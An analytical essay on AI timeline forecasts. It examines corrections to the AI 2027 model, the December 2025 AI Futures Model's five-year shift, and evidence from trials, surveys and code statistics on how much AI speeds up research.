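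The choice between exponential and superexponential growth also matters less in the benchmarks-and-gaps model than in the time horizon extension model. With Lifland's central values, the horizon in benchmarks-and-gaps has to grow only from about 2.7 hours to about 90, which takes five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 15 months with exponential growth and 12 with superexponential growth. In time horizon extension, switching from exponential to superexponential growth lowers his central estimate from 73 months to 37.

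### Errors and disagreements

The largest outright error was a faulty interpolation of how much AI speeds up research as it improves, which made the median about nine months too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted this and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

They also withdrew one argument for superexponential growth. In the April write-up, they had taken the fact that companies were releasing models sooner after training as a sign that the trend was speeding up. But if older models were held longer before release, more time passed between successive models inside the companies than the release dates suggest, and correcting for this would make recent progress look slower. The forecasters had set the probability of superexponential growth by judgement, based partly on this argument, so withdrawing it didn't automatically change the median.

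A graph published with the scenario was also wrong, though the error didn't affect the medians. Lifland had drawn its curve from a simplified trend rather than from the model. Each doubling was supposed to take 15% less time than the last, but he later found that the code applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead. Kokotajlo had compared new METR results with this curve and called them consistent with the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologized for the graph, but argued that it had made their case look weaker, because the model's central path was lower in 2025 and the new results would have looked more impressive beside it.

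Most of the other objections were to assumptions, and the largest disagreement was over superexponential growth. To show how little METR's results constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves that could each be defended as a fit to them. On METR's own exponential trend, AI reached Jurkovic's required horizon in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. If the faster pace since 2024 continued, the dates were mid-2027 and mid-2029. The model's superexponential curve with Jurkovic's central values, including research speedups, gave mid-2026 and the end of 2026. A curve that levelled off never reached either horizon.

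Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit the data, and said they relied mainly on two conceptual arguments. One was that time horizons will eventually become infinite. The other was that tasks lasting months or years depend mostly on planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. They argued that these skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier.

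In April, Lifland and Jurkovic doubted that horizons would ever become infinite, because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. By December, Lifland thought infinite horizons were likely and that he should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. That change alone would have made his model's dates earlier.

The arguments support an eventual speedup better than they support this particular curve. The time horizon could grow almost exponentially for many doublings and still become infinite later. Lifland estimated how much easier doublings become without checking what his answers implied for the model. They implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last for horizons from hours to weeks, and about 30% less for horizons from weeks to years. By his own estimate, a constant 10% was therefore too aggressive at first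 and too cautious later. He kept the form because he had found no better one that was equally simple.

Another of titotal's objections was that late doublings happen too fast. On the model's central curve, AI would go from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, hardly enough time to train a new model. The objection also applies to shorter tasks, in part of the range that determined Lifland's forecast, because doublings already take less than a month by the time the curve reaches 10 years, his central requirement.

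The critic titotal also argued that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little support from data or theory. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. They added a warning to the write-up that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

### How far the corrections moved the medians

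Lifland's first corrections are dated 7 May 2025, but he didn't put them on the website until June. Peter Johnson, another reader who received $500, suggested or inspired all of them. The corrections moved the time horizon extension median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. Lifland also published the effect of each change.

| Change in May 2025 | Time horizon extension, months | Benchmarks-and-gaps, months |
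|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of growth in computation | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |
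| Sum of the separate effects | +21 | +13 |
| Published change in the median | +18 | +15 |

Lifland ran 5,000 simulations for each change and warned that the effects weren't precise to within a month or two, which is why they don't add up to the published totals. If he measured each change separately against the April model, interactions between the changes would also add to the mismatch.

The largest change is to assume, as Davidson's model does, that each doubling of total research effort to date gives the same amount of progress. If researchers have put in 10 units of effort so far and add 5 a year, doubling the total takes two years. If AI raises the yearly effort to 10, that doubling takes one year, but the next one needs 20 more units and takes two years again. AI help therefore brings the SC forward by less than it did in the April model.

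The next largest change gave superexponential growth a 25% chance of applying from the start and let it begin later in many of the other runs. This moved the median later for time horizon extension, which starts from short tasks, and slightly earlier for the other variant because it starts from longer ones. The critique questioned why an exponential trend would suddenly become superexponential later. Lifland answered that the conceptual argument for superexponential growth is much stronger at long horizons, though he wasn't sure he had found the right way to model it.

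After these changes, the two variants still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of an SC by the end of 2027. In their first response to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that the critique wasn't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later added a note that changes resulting from the critique might plausibly move the median significantly.

Lifland and Kokotajlo eventually published a time horizon extension forecast that included all the corrections and a few small improvements of their own. Its median was November 2029, 27 months later than in April, and the chance of a superhuman coder (SC) by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The May changes account for 18 of the 27 months, and the other nine match the effect they measured when they fixed only the interpolation error in the April version. If that fix has the same effect in the benchmarks-and-gaps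 model, that model's median would move from March 2030 to about the end of 2030.

The listed May changes do not alter the 15-minute starting horizon, the initial doubling time or the required horizon. A correction to the code or to an equation can therefore move a published date by more than two years with no new evidence about AI. Someone who saw only the dates August 2027 and November 2029 could easily conclude that progress had slowed.

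Outsiders can easily make this mistake. When Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028, Zvi attributed the change to events since the scenario's publication in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. Kokotajlo said that he had already moved it while the team was still writing the scenario, and Lifland attributed much of the move to the team's timelines model.

The most likely year moved less than the median. In the time horizon extension model, the May corrections moved it from 2026 to 2027. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, it was 2027 before the corrections, and 2027 and 2028 were about equally likely afterwards.

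In December 2025, shortly before the project replaced the model, Lifland and Jurkovic added one of the last corrections to it. They noted that Lifland had mistakenly estimated the cost-and-speed gap by reasoning about speed and cost, when he should have reasoned about speed and the number of copies. The correct calculation would have given him 0.7 years from RE-Bench data or 1.9 years from Epoch AI's price data, compared with the 6.9 months he had used. They did not report the effect on the median, but a longer gap would have made it later still.

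## The AI Futures Model of December 2025

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's median parameters, the date for a Superhuman Coder (SC) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Unlike Cotra, the group estimated how many years each of its changes accounted for.

The announcement originally gave the shift as about three years. On 8 January 2026 the group corrected an error in the comparison, which moved the new model's date slightly later. The announcement now gives a range of three to five years.

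### From time horizons to an Automated Coder

The new model's main coding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). For the calculation, an AC is an AI that could use 5% of a company's compute to do as much coding by itself as all of the company's human coders working without AI. An AC is a lower bar than an SC, but the group compared the new and old models using the SC, so the change of milestone doesn't account for any of the five-year difference.

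The model uses METR's time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an AC requires. It first simulates past progress with human researchers alone to estimate the leading AI system's effective compute at each date. These estimates convert METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute. The model then extends that trend until the horizon is long enough for an AC.

Lifland set the required horizon at about 125 years, up from 10 years in April, and Kokotajlo chose a lower figure. One reader thought even three years was far more than necessary, because by then experiments and the choice of what to try would limit research more than coding would. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too high.

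The rest of the program calculates how fast effective compute grows. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve and reaches 100% at the AC's level of effective compute. Until then, people do the remaining tasks, and these slow the rest of the work. Adding coders also has diminishing returns. With the default settings, four times as many coders do the work only about twice as fast.

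Coding speed and the compute available for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run:

experiments = [α × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here C is experiment compute, L is coding speed and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ is about −0.155, which means that more of one input can only partly make up for a shortage of the other. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste, or skill at choosing and interpreting them. The effort then improves software efficiency, S:

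yearly increase in S = S^(1 − β) × research effort

The parameter β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets more efficient. Better software raises effective compute, which enables AI to do more of the coding and improve the software further. In most of the group's simulations, software contributes more to progress than larger training runs do.

### The five-year breakdown

The last column of the table applies the distinction between new numbers in an existing model and new or corrected equations.

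| Change | Effect on the SC date | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | about 1 year later | Parameter |
| Less help from AI in research before an SC | about 2 years later | Structural |
| Slower growth of the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year later | Parameter |
| Experiment compute added as an input | about 1 year later | Structural |
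| Total | about 5 years later | |

About 0.6 years of the one-year delay from new parameter estimates comes from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's old median parameters predicted. The two models were only about nine months apart, so horizons would have had to barely grow in that time to account for the full 0.6 years. Part of it therefore probably comes from assuming a slower pace for future doublings. The group didn't count METR's 50% horizons, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well.

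Lifland's higher required horizon probably accounts for some of the other 0.4 years. Raising it from 10 to 125 years adds 3.6 doublings. On April's superexponential curve, doublings that late take about three weeks each, so they add only about two and a half months, even without any help from AI.

The two-year entry reflects a smaller assumed speedup from AI that automates only part of the research.

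The forecast of slower growth in compute and staff adds another year. The April model already had forecasts for both, so this revision changes their values. The group saw a significant chance that growth would slow soon as companies ran into limits on chips, investment, energy and hiring.

How much a compute slowdown matters depends on where software progress comes from. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that their growth rates must be proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute would then double the time it takes the horizon to double. Their assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving itself without more compute. The AI Futures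 Model allows one and also lets extra labour improve software, so a compute slowdown should delay its milestones by less.

One reader of the announcement argued for a weaker link, expecting METR's trend to stay straight over time unless investment stops or AI greatly speeds up research, much as computer chips improved steadily for decades. Chip progress up to 2010 does track time slightly better than it tracks cumulative investment. Another reader replied with a 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, which found that cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. If time is the better predictor, a moderate slowdown in compute shouldn't move the SC date much, and most of the year it contributes to the shift would disappear.

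Adding experiment compute accounts for the last year of the revision. In the April model, labour was the only input to software progress. In the new one, a company with many more coders still has to wait for its experiments to run. A company with a hundred times as many coders codes about ten times as fast. If compute and coding speed have equal weight and experiment compute stays the same, it can run only about 2.9 times as many experiments. With labour as the only input, its research effort would have risen tenfold.

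### Whether another order would change the split

The announcement gives one figure for each change but not the order in which the group made them. The figures add up to the full shift, as they must when a forecaster makes the changes in sequence. But the figures are rounded, so effects measured separately could also appear to add up to the full shift, even if they really totalled four or six years.

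The order probably matters most for slower compute growth and experiment compute, because adding experiment compute as an input means that slower compute growth delays the milestone in a second way. In a simplified example, an SC requires another 4.2 OOM of effective compute. Effective compute grows by 1.0 OOM a year, with 0.6 from training compute and 0.4 from software, so the SC arrives in 4.2 years.

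If compute growth halves, the total falls to 0.7 OOM a year and the wait rises to 6 years. If half of software progress comes from growth in experiment compute, the slowdown also cuts software progress from 0.4 to 0.3 OOM a year. The total then falls to 0.6 OOM a year and the wait rises to 7 years.

| Order | Slower compute growth | Experiment compute as an input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth first | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
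| Experiment compute first | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

When experiment compute comes first, it has no effect, because compute is still growing at the old rate and software improves as fast as before. The example exaggerates the difference because it leaves out AI's help with research, which experiment compute would limit even if compute growth didn't slow. Still, the two-year total for slower growth and experiment compute is more reliable than the even split between them.

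The effect of adding experiment compute also overlaps with the two-year change to research automation. The more AI speeds up coding, the more a shortage of experiment compute holds research back. If the group had added experiment compute before reducing the speedup, the addition would probably have accounted for more than a year and the reduction for less than two.

Structural changes account for about three of the five years. The overlap between those two changes doesn't affect this total, because both are structural, but the overlap between experiment compute and slower compute growth does. If most of the year attributed to experiment compute were attributed to slower growth instead, parameter changes would account for nearly three years and structural changes for slightly more than two.

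### Better modelling or new evidence

The AI Futures Project stated that improvements to its modelling had changed its views more than new empirical evidence had. The breakdown supports this for the model's output. Only 0.6 years of the shift, from slower time horizons, clearly comes from observing AI progress. Even if all the new parameter estimates and slower growth forecasts count as evidence, they add up to two years, compared with three for the structural changes.

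That generous count is so close that rounding or a different order could reverse it. It also treats every new number as an observation, though some are judgements. For example, no measurement showed that an AC needs a horizon of 125 years. The expected slowdown in compute and hiring is a forecast, although evidence about companies' plans may have influenced it. The forecasters' stated beliefs moved less than the model's output, so the breakdown can't show how much of the change in their beliefs came from either source.

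The group also attributed the five-year shift primarily to better modelling of research automation. The reduced speedup accounts for only 40% of the shift. The claim is right if it includes experiment compute, which also limits how much AI labour can accelerate research and brings the total to 60%.

The new model's median is about five years later than the April version's, but that shift includes corrections Lifland and Kokotajlo had already made to the April model. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that those corrections alone moved the median of the simulations 27 months later. Replacing the corrected model with the new one therefore accounts for the remaining 33 months or so.

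### Median parameters and the 3.25-year figure

The group divided the shift among the four changes using a single run with every parameter at its median, because one trajectory is easier to follow than a distribution. The medians of the simulations are also about five years apart, though the four changes may account for different shares of that gap. In the simulations, the probability of an SC by August 2027, the old model's median, fell from 50% to 9%, which lowers the odds by a factor of about ten.

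In April, Lifland considered superexponential and exponential growth equally likely, so his median parameters don't determine which curve the old model should follow. With those parameters, the old model gives January 2027 for a superexponential trend and September 2028 for an exponential one. The new date of December 2031 is almost five years later than the superexponential date and 3.25 years later than the exponential one.

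The group used the superexponential date because the new model's median parameters also produce a superexponential trend. This is the better starting point for an attribution, because starting from the exponential date adds the switch to a superexponential trend as another change. That switch moves the date 20 months earlier and the other changes move it 59 months later, for a net shift of 39 months (3.25 years) later. The smaller figure therefore doesn't mean that the other changes had less effect.

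The smaller figure may still fairly describe how far Lifland's central forecast moved. If the three April curves are ranked from fastest to slowest, the superexponential curve accounts for the first 45% of the probability and the exponential curve for the next 45%, so the median curve is exponential.

### How much the shape of the trend matters

Kokotajlo reran the new model with his own parameters and a purely exponential trend. His date for an AC moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, close to the recent pace, the date was 2030.

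Readers and members of the group tried similar changes on the public website. One of its settings, the doubling difficulty growth factor, sets how much progress each doubling of the horizon takes relative to the previous one. The trend is exponential if the factor is 1 and superexponential if it is lower. The AI Futures Project says the website originally used Lifland's parameters by default and later switched to Kokotajlo's. The website runs below almost certainly used Lifland's, because their dates are much later than those Kokotajlo's parameters produce.

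| Parameters | Change | Date for an AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | None | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | Exponential trend | 2034 |
| Kokotajlo | Exponential trend, doubling time of about 4 months | 2030 |
| Website default | Difficulty factor of 0.99 | January 2040 |
| Website default | Current doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 |
| Website default | Exponential trend | 2042 |

In the April model, switching between an exponential and a superexponential trend moved Lifland's SC date by only 20 months. In the new model, the same switch moves Kokotajlo's AC date by five years and Lifland's by more than ten. One likely reason is that the April model assumed so much help from AI that even an exponential trend soon sped up. With less help, the dates depend more on the trend. Lifland's high required horizon also adds many doublings, which take little time on a superexponential curve but much longer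 on an exponential one.

METR (2026) found that changing the difficulty factor alone could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. This one parameter could therefore move the date by more than all the changes in the five-year breakdown combined. METR also suspected that the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the factor precisely.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept the other parameters fixed in his runs. He interprets a horizon of one month to mean that a company is better off using AI for coding tasks much shorter than a month and hiring a person for much longer ones. Under this definition, he expects the horizon to eventually become infinite, which can't happen on an exponential trend. A forecaster who prefers an exponential trend therefore needs another interpretation of the horizon, and perhaps a different requirement for an AC. The 2034 date combines an exponential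 trend with a requirement that Kokotajlo chose for a superexponential one.

He also doubted that the four-month doubling time would last. METR's trend had steepened since 2024, which could be an early sign of superexponential growth. But other benchmarks had sped up too, including some that he had no reason to expect to grow superexponentially. He thought it more likely that progress had sped up because companies were rapidly increasing the share of their training compute spent on reinforcement learning. They can't keep doing this once reinforcement learning takes up most of that compute, so he expected progress to return toward its long-run pace. If it does, an exponential trend would give a date later than 2030.

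Forecasters can also avoid some of these choices by using a simpler model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes one with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It doesn't separate coding from research taste, so its author considers it suitable for predicting when AI will automate research but not how fast AI will improve afterwards. Its date of around 2032 is close to Lifland's date for an SC, but automating 99% of AI research is a different milestone, so the agreement only weakly supports either model.

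## The assumed speedup from partly automated research

AI that can't yet do all of a company's coding can still help the people building its successor. Forecasters therefore have to assume how much AI speeds up research today, how much it will at the milestone, and how the speedup grows in between. New assumptions about the speedup account for about two of the five years in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 breakdown. Davidson's takeoff model relies on the same kind of feedback.

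In his AXRP interview, Lifland defined software research uplift as how much faster a company is improving its AI software at a given moment than it would with human researchers alone. At an uplift of 2x, progress is twice as fast. Coding uplift is the speedup of programming only and is usually larger.

### The path between today and the milestone

Suppose uplift is 1.1x today and will be 5x at the milestone. The April 2025 model filled in the values between by interpolating in logarithms. When AI had covered half of the orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute still needed for a Superhuman Coder (SC), it was also halfway in the logarithm of uplift:

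uplift = 1.1 × (5 ÷ 1.1)^x

where x is the share of the gap that AI has covered. Halfway, at x = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 1.1 × 5, or about 2.3x. A more back-loaded path has the same two ends but leaves most of the increase until late. If x² replaces x in the formula, for example, uplift is only 1.6x at the halfway point.

To see how this affects the date, suppose human researchers alone would need ten years to reach the milestone, with half of their progress coming from better software and half from larger training runs. Uplift multiplies only the software half, so a year with AI's help is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × uplift years of human-only progress. The table keeps uplift fixed within each year.

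| Year | Uplift, logarithmic path | Progress so far, in human-only years | Uplift, back-loaded path | Progress so far, in human-only years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 2.19 | 1.12 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 3.46 | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 1.86 | 4.89 | 1.28 | 4.34 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 6.54 | 1.46 | 5.57 |
| 6 | 2.96 | 8.53 | 1.76 | 6.95 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 10 after 0.6 of the year | 2.29 | 8.59 |
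| 8 | – | – | 3.37 | 10 after 0.6 of the year |

The waits are 6.6 and 7.6 years, or 6.1 and 7.2 if uplift rises continuously instead of once a year. Either way, the forecaster's date moves by about a year when she changes only her guess about the middle of the path.

A higher estimate of today's uplift moves the date earlier. On the logarithmic path, starting at 1.5x instead of 1.1x shortens the wait from 6.1 years to 5.5.

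But if AI is already helping, recent trends include some of that help, and a forecaster can easily count it twice. The AI Futures Project used to treat the current rate of progress as what humans would have achieved alone, and corrected this in August 2026. In the example, an uplift of 1.5x makes progress 1.25 times as fast as it would be with humans alone. A forecaster who mistook this for the human-only pace would put the gap at eight years instead of ten and date the milestone about a year too early.

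### The interpolation error

A bug in the April 2025 model's interpolation code made uplift too high between the present and an SC. According to the AI Futures Project, this bug accounts for half of the difference in intermediate uplift between the old model and the new one. The other half comes from the intended logarithmic path, which is itself more optimistic than the new model. For example, if the new model's uplift halfway were 1.6x and the intended path gave 2.3x, the faulty code would have given about 3x.

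Only the bug was a mistake in the ordinary sense. The logarithmic path was a guess that the group no longer holds.

The new model calculates uplift from the share of coding tasks that AI can do, so the path doesn't have to be guessed. Most of the uplift tends to come late. In the simplest case, AI does its tasks instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The work then goes twice as fast when half of it is automated, five times as fast at 80%, and 20 times as fast at 95%. Going from 0% to 50% adds less speed than going from 80% to 90%.

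### Why a lasting 2x uplift doesn't double progress for good

The April model also assumed that an uplift of 2x would double the speed of software progress for as long as the uplift lasted. Lifland later explained to AXRP why this was wrong. Uplift compares people with AI to people without it at the same stage of research, not to people in an earlier year, when easier improvements were still available. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI provides an uplift of a million when algorithms are already almost as efficient as they can be. The company would make very little progress, although the same AI would speed up today's research enormously.

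The new model's equation for software efficiency, S, is what economists call semi-endogenous. Written as a growth rate, with E for research effort, it is:

growth rate of S = E ÷ S^β

If β were zero, doubling effort (E) would permanently double the growth rate of S, as in the April model. When β is positive, growth slows as S rises, unless effort rises too. In the long run, the growth rate of S equals the growth rate of E divided by β, so it doesn't depend on the level of effort.

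Suppose β is 1 and human research effort doubles every year, so that software efficiency also doubles every year. Then AI arrives and permanently doubles the effort.

| Years since AI arrived | Efficiency without AI | With a lasting 2x uplift | With 2x uplift as the April model treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 256 |

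Efficiency triples in the first year, but by the fourth it grows only 2.07-fold, almost the same as without AI. The company ends up about one year ahead of where it would have been. In general, permanently doubling effort gives a head start about as long as human effort would have taken to double by itself, so progress stays faster only if uplift keeps rising.

The same equation can be applied to the ten-year example, again with human effort doubling every year.

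| Wait for the milestone, in years | Logarithmic path | Back-loaded path |
|---|---|---|
| Without diminishing returns | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| With diminishing returns | 9.0 | 9.1 |

AI's help now saves one year instead of nearly four. The shape of the path now barely matters, because even a large early uplift gives only a limited head start. How much each correction contributes therefore depends on which one the forecaster makes first. If she changes the path first, it accounts for 1.1 years of the difference and diminishing returns for 1.9. If she adds diminishing returns first, they account for 2.9 years and the path for 0.1.

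The AI Futures Project avoided this problem by giving both changes a single two-year entry. The example also exaggerates the overlap. In the time horizon variant of the April model, the corrections for diminishing returns (13 months) and for the bug (nine months) seem to have had nearly independent effects, possibly because slower growth in human effort shortens the delay from diminishing returns. The corrections total 22 months, close to the two-year entry, although that entry comes from a single run with median parameters and also includes the switch away from the logarithmic path.

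### How experiments limit the speedup

A company with unlimited coding labour would still have a fixed amount of experiment compute and the same skill at choosing experiments. Lifland thought the new model implied an uplift of about 15x for such a company.

Greenblatt offers a simpler formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026:

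speed of AI research = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

The labour speedup is what he calls serial labour acceleration. It is the factor by which every employee would have to work faster, without any AI, for the company to be as productive as it is now. He also estimates that about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. With experiment compute held constant, his formula gives these results:

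| Labour speedup | Speed of AI research | Speed of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2.0x |

Greenblatt was unsure about the exponents and thought 0.3 or 0.7 for labour was somewhat plausible. With a labour speedup of 4x, those values would make all AI progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast.

Anthropic expects a much weaker effect. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, it reported an uplift of about 4x and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much, or about 40x. The equivalent figure is 5.3x in Greenblatt's formula and, by his understanding, about 8x in the AI Futures Model. Greenblatt's formula would need an exponent on labour of only about 0.25 to give Anthropic's figure. Anthropic hasn't published the model behind its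 estimate. Greenblatt was very sceptical of the estimate, unless the 4x measures something much looser than serial labour acceleration.

### Randomized trials of programmers

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign whether programmers can use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They studied 16 developers working on mature projects, on which the developers had an average of five years' experience. The developers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

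Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a speedup factor of about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These central estimates correspond to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x, but both intervals include no effect.

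METR thinks these numbers are too low because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A few such tasks can change the result a lot. If ten tasks each take an hour by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, all ten take 7.25 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.4x. If the developer withholds those three tasks from the trial, the measured uplift is only 1.05x.

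METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made their hours hard to record. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much.

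### What people report about themselves

Surveys give higher numbers. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported being 3 times as fast with AI. Median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. On one of these questions, the median respondent estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

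The 1.3x figure for March 2025 is close to the speedup that developers in the first trial believed they were getting at about that time, when they were actually slower with AI. The two groups did different work, so this doesn't prove that the survey respondents were wrong, but it is a reason to doubt their later figures too. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

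The sample wasn't representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

In a 2025 Anthropic survey, employees reported using Claude for 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams about the unreleased Mythos Preview. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published that June, reports that the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much as without any AI. The April system card gives a geometric mean of about 4x, apparently from the same poll. A geometric mean is less affected by a few huge answers than an ordinary average. The AI Futures Project compared Anthropic's surveys and found that reported uplift had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months.

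Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than 4x, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Greenblatt put the labour speedup at about 1.55x in April, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and called this a low-confidence guess. He believed the estimates of Anthropic employees who had thought about the subject in detail were closer to 1.5x than to 4x. By August his private estimate was 1.7x for all AI research labour, according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo weighed that estimate together with the trials and the surveys, and settled on 2x for coding.

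### Why trials and self-reports disagree

Part of the gap comes from people misjudging their own speed. The first trial compared estimated and measured speed for the same people on the same tasks, and the estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. The trial used early tools, and some of the error may have come from inexperience with them.

Self-reported speedups can also overstate how much AI accelerates research because they include work that people wouldn't have done without it. A researcher who uses AI to do in one week what would have taken her four weeks by hand can truthfully report a 4x speedup. But if two and a half of those four weeks would have gone into a data dashboard that she would never have built without AI, the work she needed has gone only 1.5 times as fast, and the dashboard adds a little value beyond that. Anthropic's 2025 survey found that 27% of the work its staff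 did with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Its 2026 poll tried to exclude such work by asking only about projects that people would have pursued anyway.

Greenblatt added that "4x productivity" could mean that everyone works four times as fast, that the company has four times as many people, or that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Having four times as many people is worth much less than having everyone work four times as fast, because some work has to happen in sequence. He complained that Anthropic hadn't published the question it asked.

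The trials have the opposite bias because they leave out the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. They also measured ordinary open-source work with public models, whereas Anthropic's staff were using a stronger, unreleased model. The uplift at AI companies in early 2026 was therefore probably above the follow-up trial's 1.04x to 1.2x and below the poll's 4x. That range is wide enough to move a forecast by a year or more in either direction.

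### Why coding uplift overstates research uplift

Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used the figure to estimate how much more research each person was producing. He assumed that researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and that AI doesn't help with the other half:

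research uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.8x

This formula assumes that people still spend half of their time on code, but they may respond to faster coding by doing more of it or less. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, they will move to those tasks. In one such case they spend only 17% of their time coding, so each hour of coding must be 23 times as productive for total coding output to rise eightfold. If code can instead replace most other work, they might spend 95% of their time coding, and each hour need only be 4.2 times as productive. Research uplift is about the same in both cases, 2.75x in the first and 3.07x in the second.

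The stability is partly a coincidence. To a first approximation, the result doesn't depend on how well code substitutes for other work when output has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to 8.

AI probably speeds up the less important code more, though. Adjusting for that, Kwa estimated a research uplift of 2.3x to 2.7x. AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the middle estimate, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and research uplift falls to about 1.8x to 2.1x.

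Kwa's central estimate was a 2.5x speedup from coding agents alone. This could be too low, because he assumed no help with anything except code. Even a 1.3x speedup of the other work would raise the simple estimate from 2.8x to 3.2x. The central estimate could also be too high if researchers are writing code because it has become fun. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

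Researchers' uplift also overstates the effect on progress, because experiments need computation. With Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa's 2.8x for researchers becomes 1.77x for research as a whole. This is why Anthropic could report a 4x uplift among its staff and still put the effect on overall progress below 2x. Anthropic also checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real but smaller than it first appeared, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Code review had become another bottleneck, because AI could write code faster than people could read it.

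| Source | Period | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | Coding speed, randomized trial | 0.84x |
| METR, follow-up trial | From August 2025 | Coding speed, randomized trial | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| METR, survey | Early 2026 | Value of work, self-reported | 1.4x to 2x |
| METR, survey | Early 2026 | Speed, self-reported | 3x |
| Anthropic, poll | March 2026 | Output, self-reported | 4x |
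| Redwood Research | April 2026 | Labour speedup, judgement | 1.55x |
| Kwa | Second quarter of 2026 | Research output, calculated from code | 2.5x |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Coding speed, judgement | 2x |

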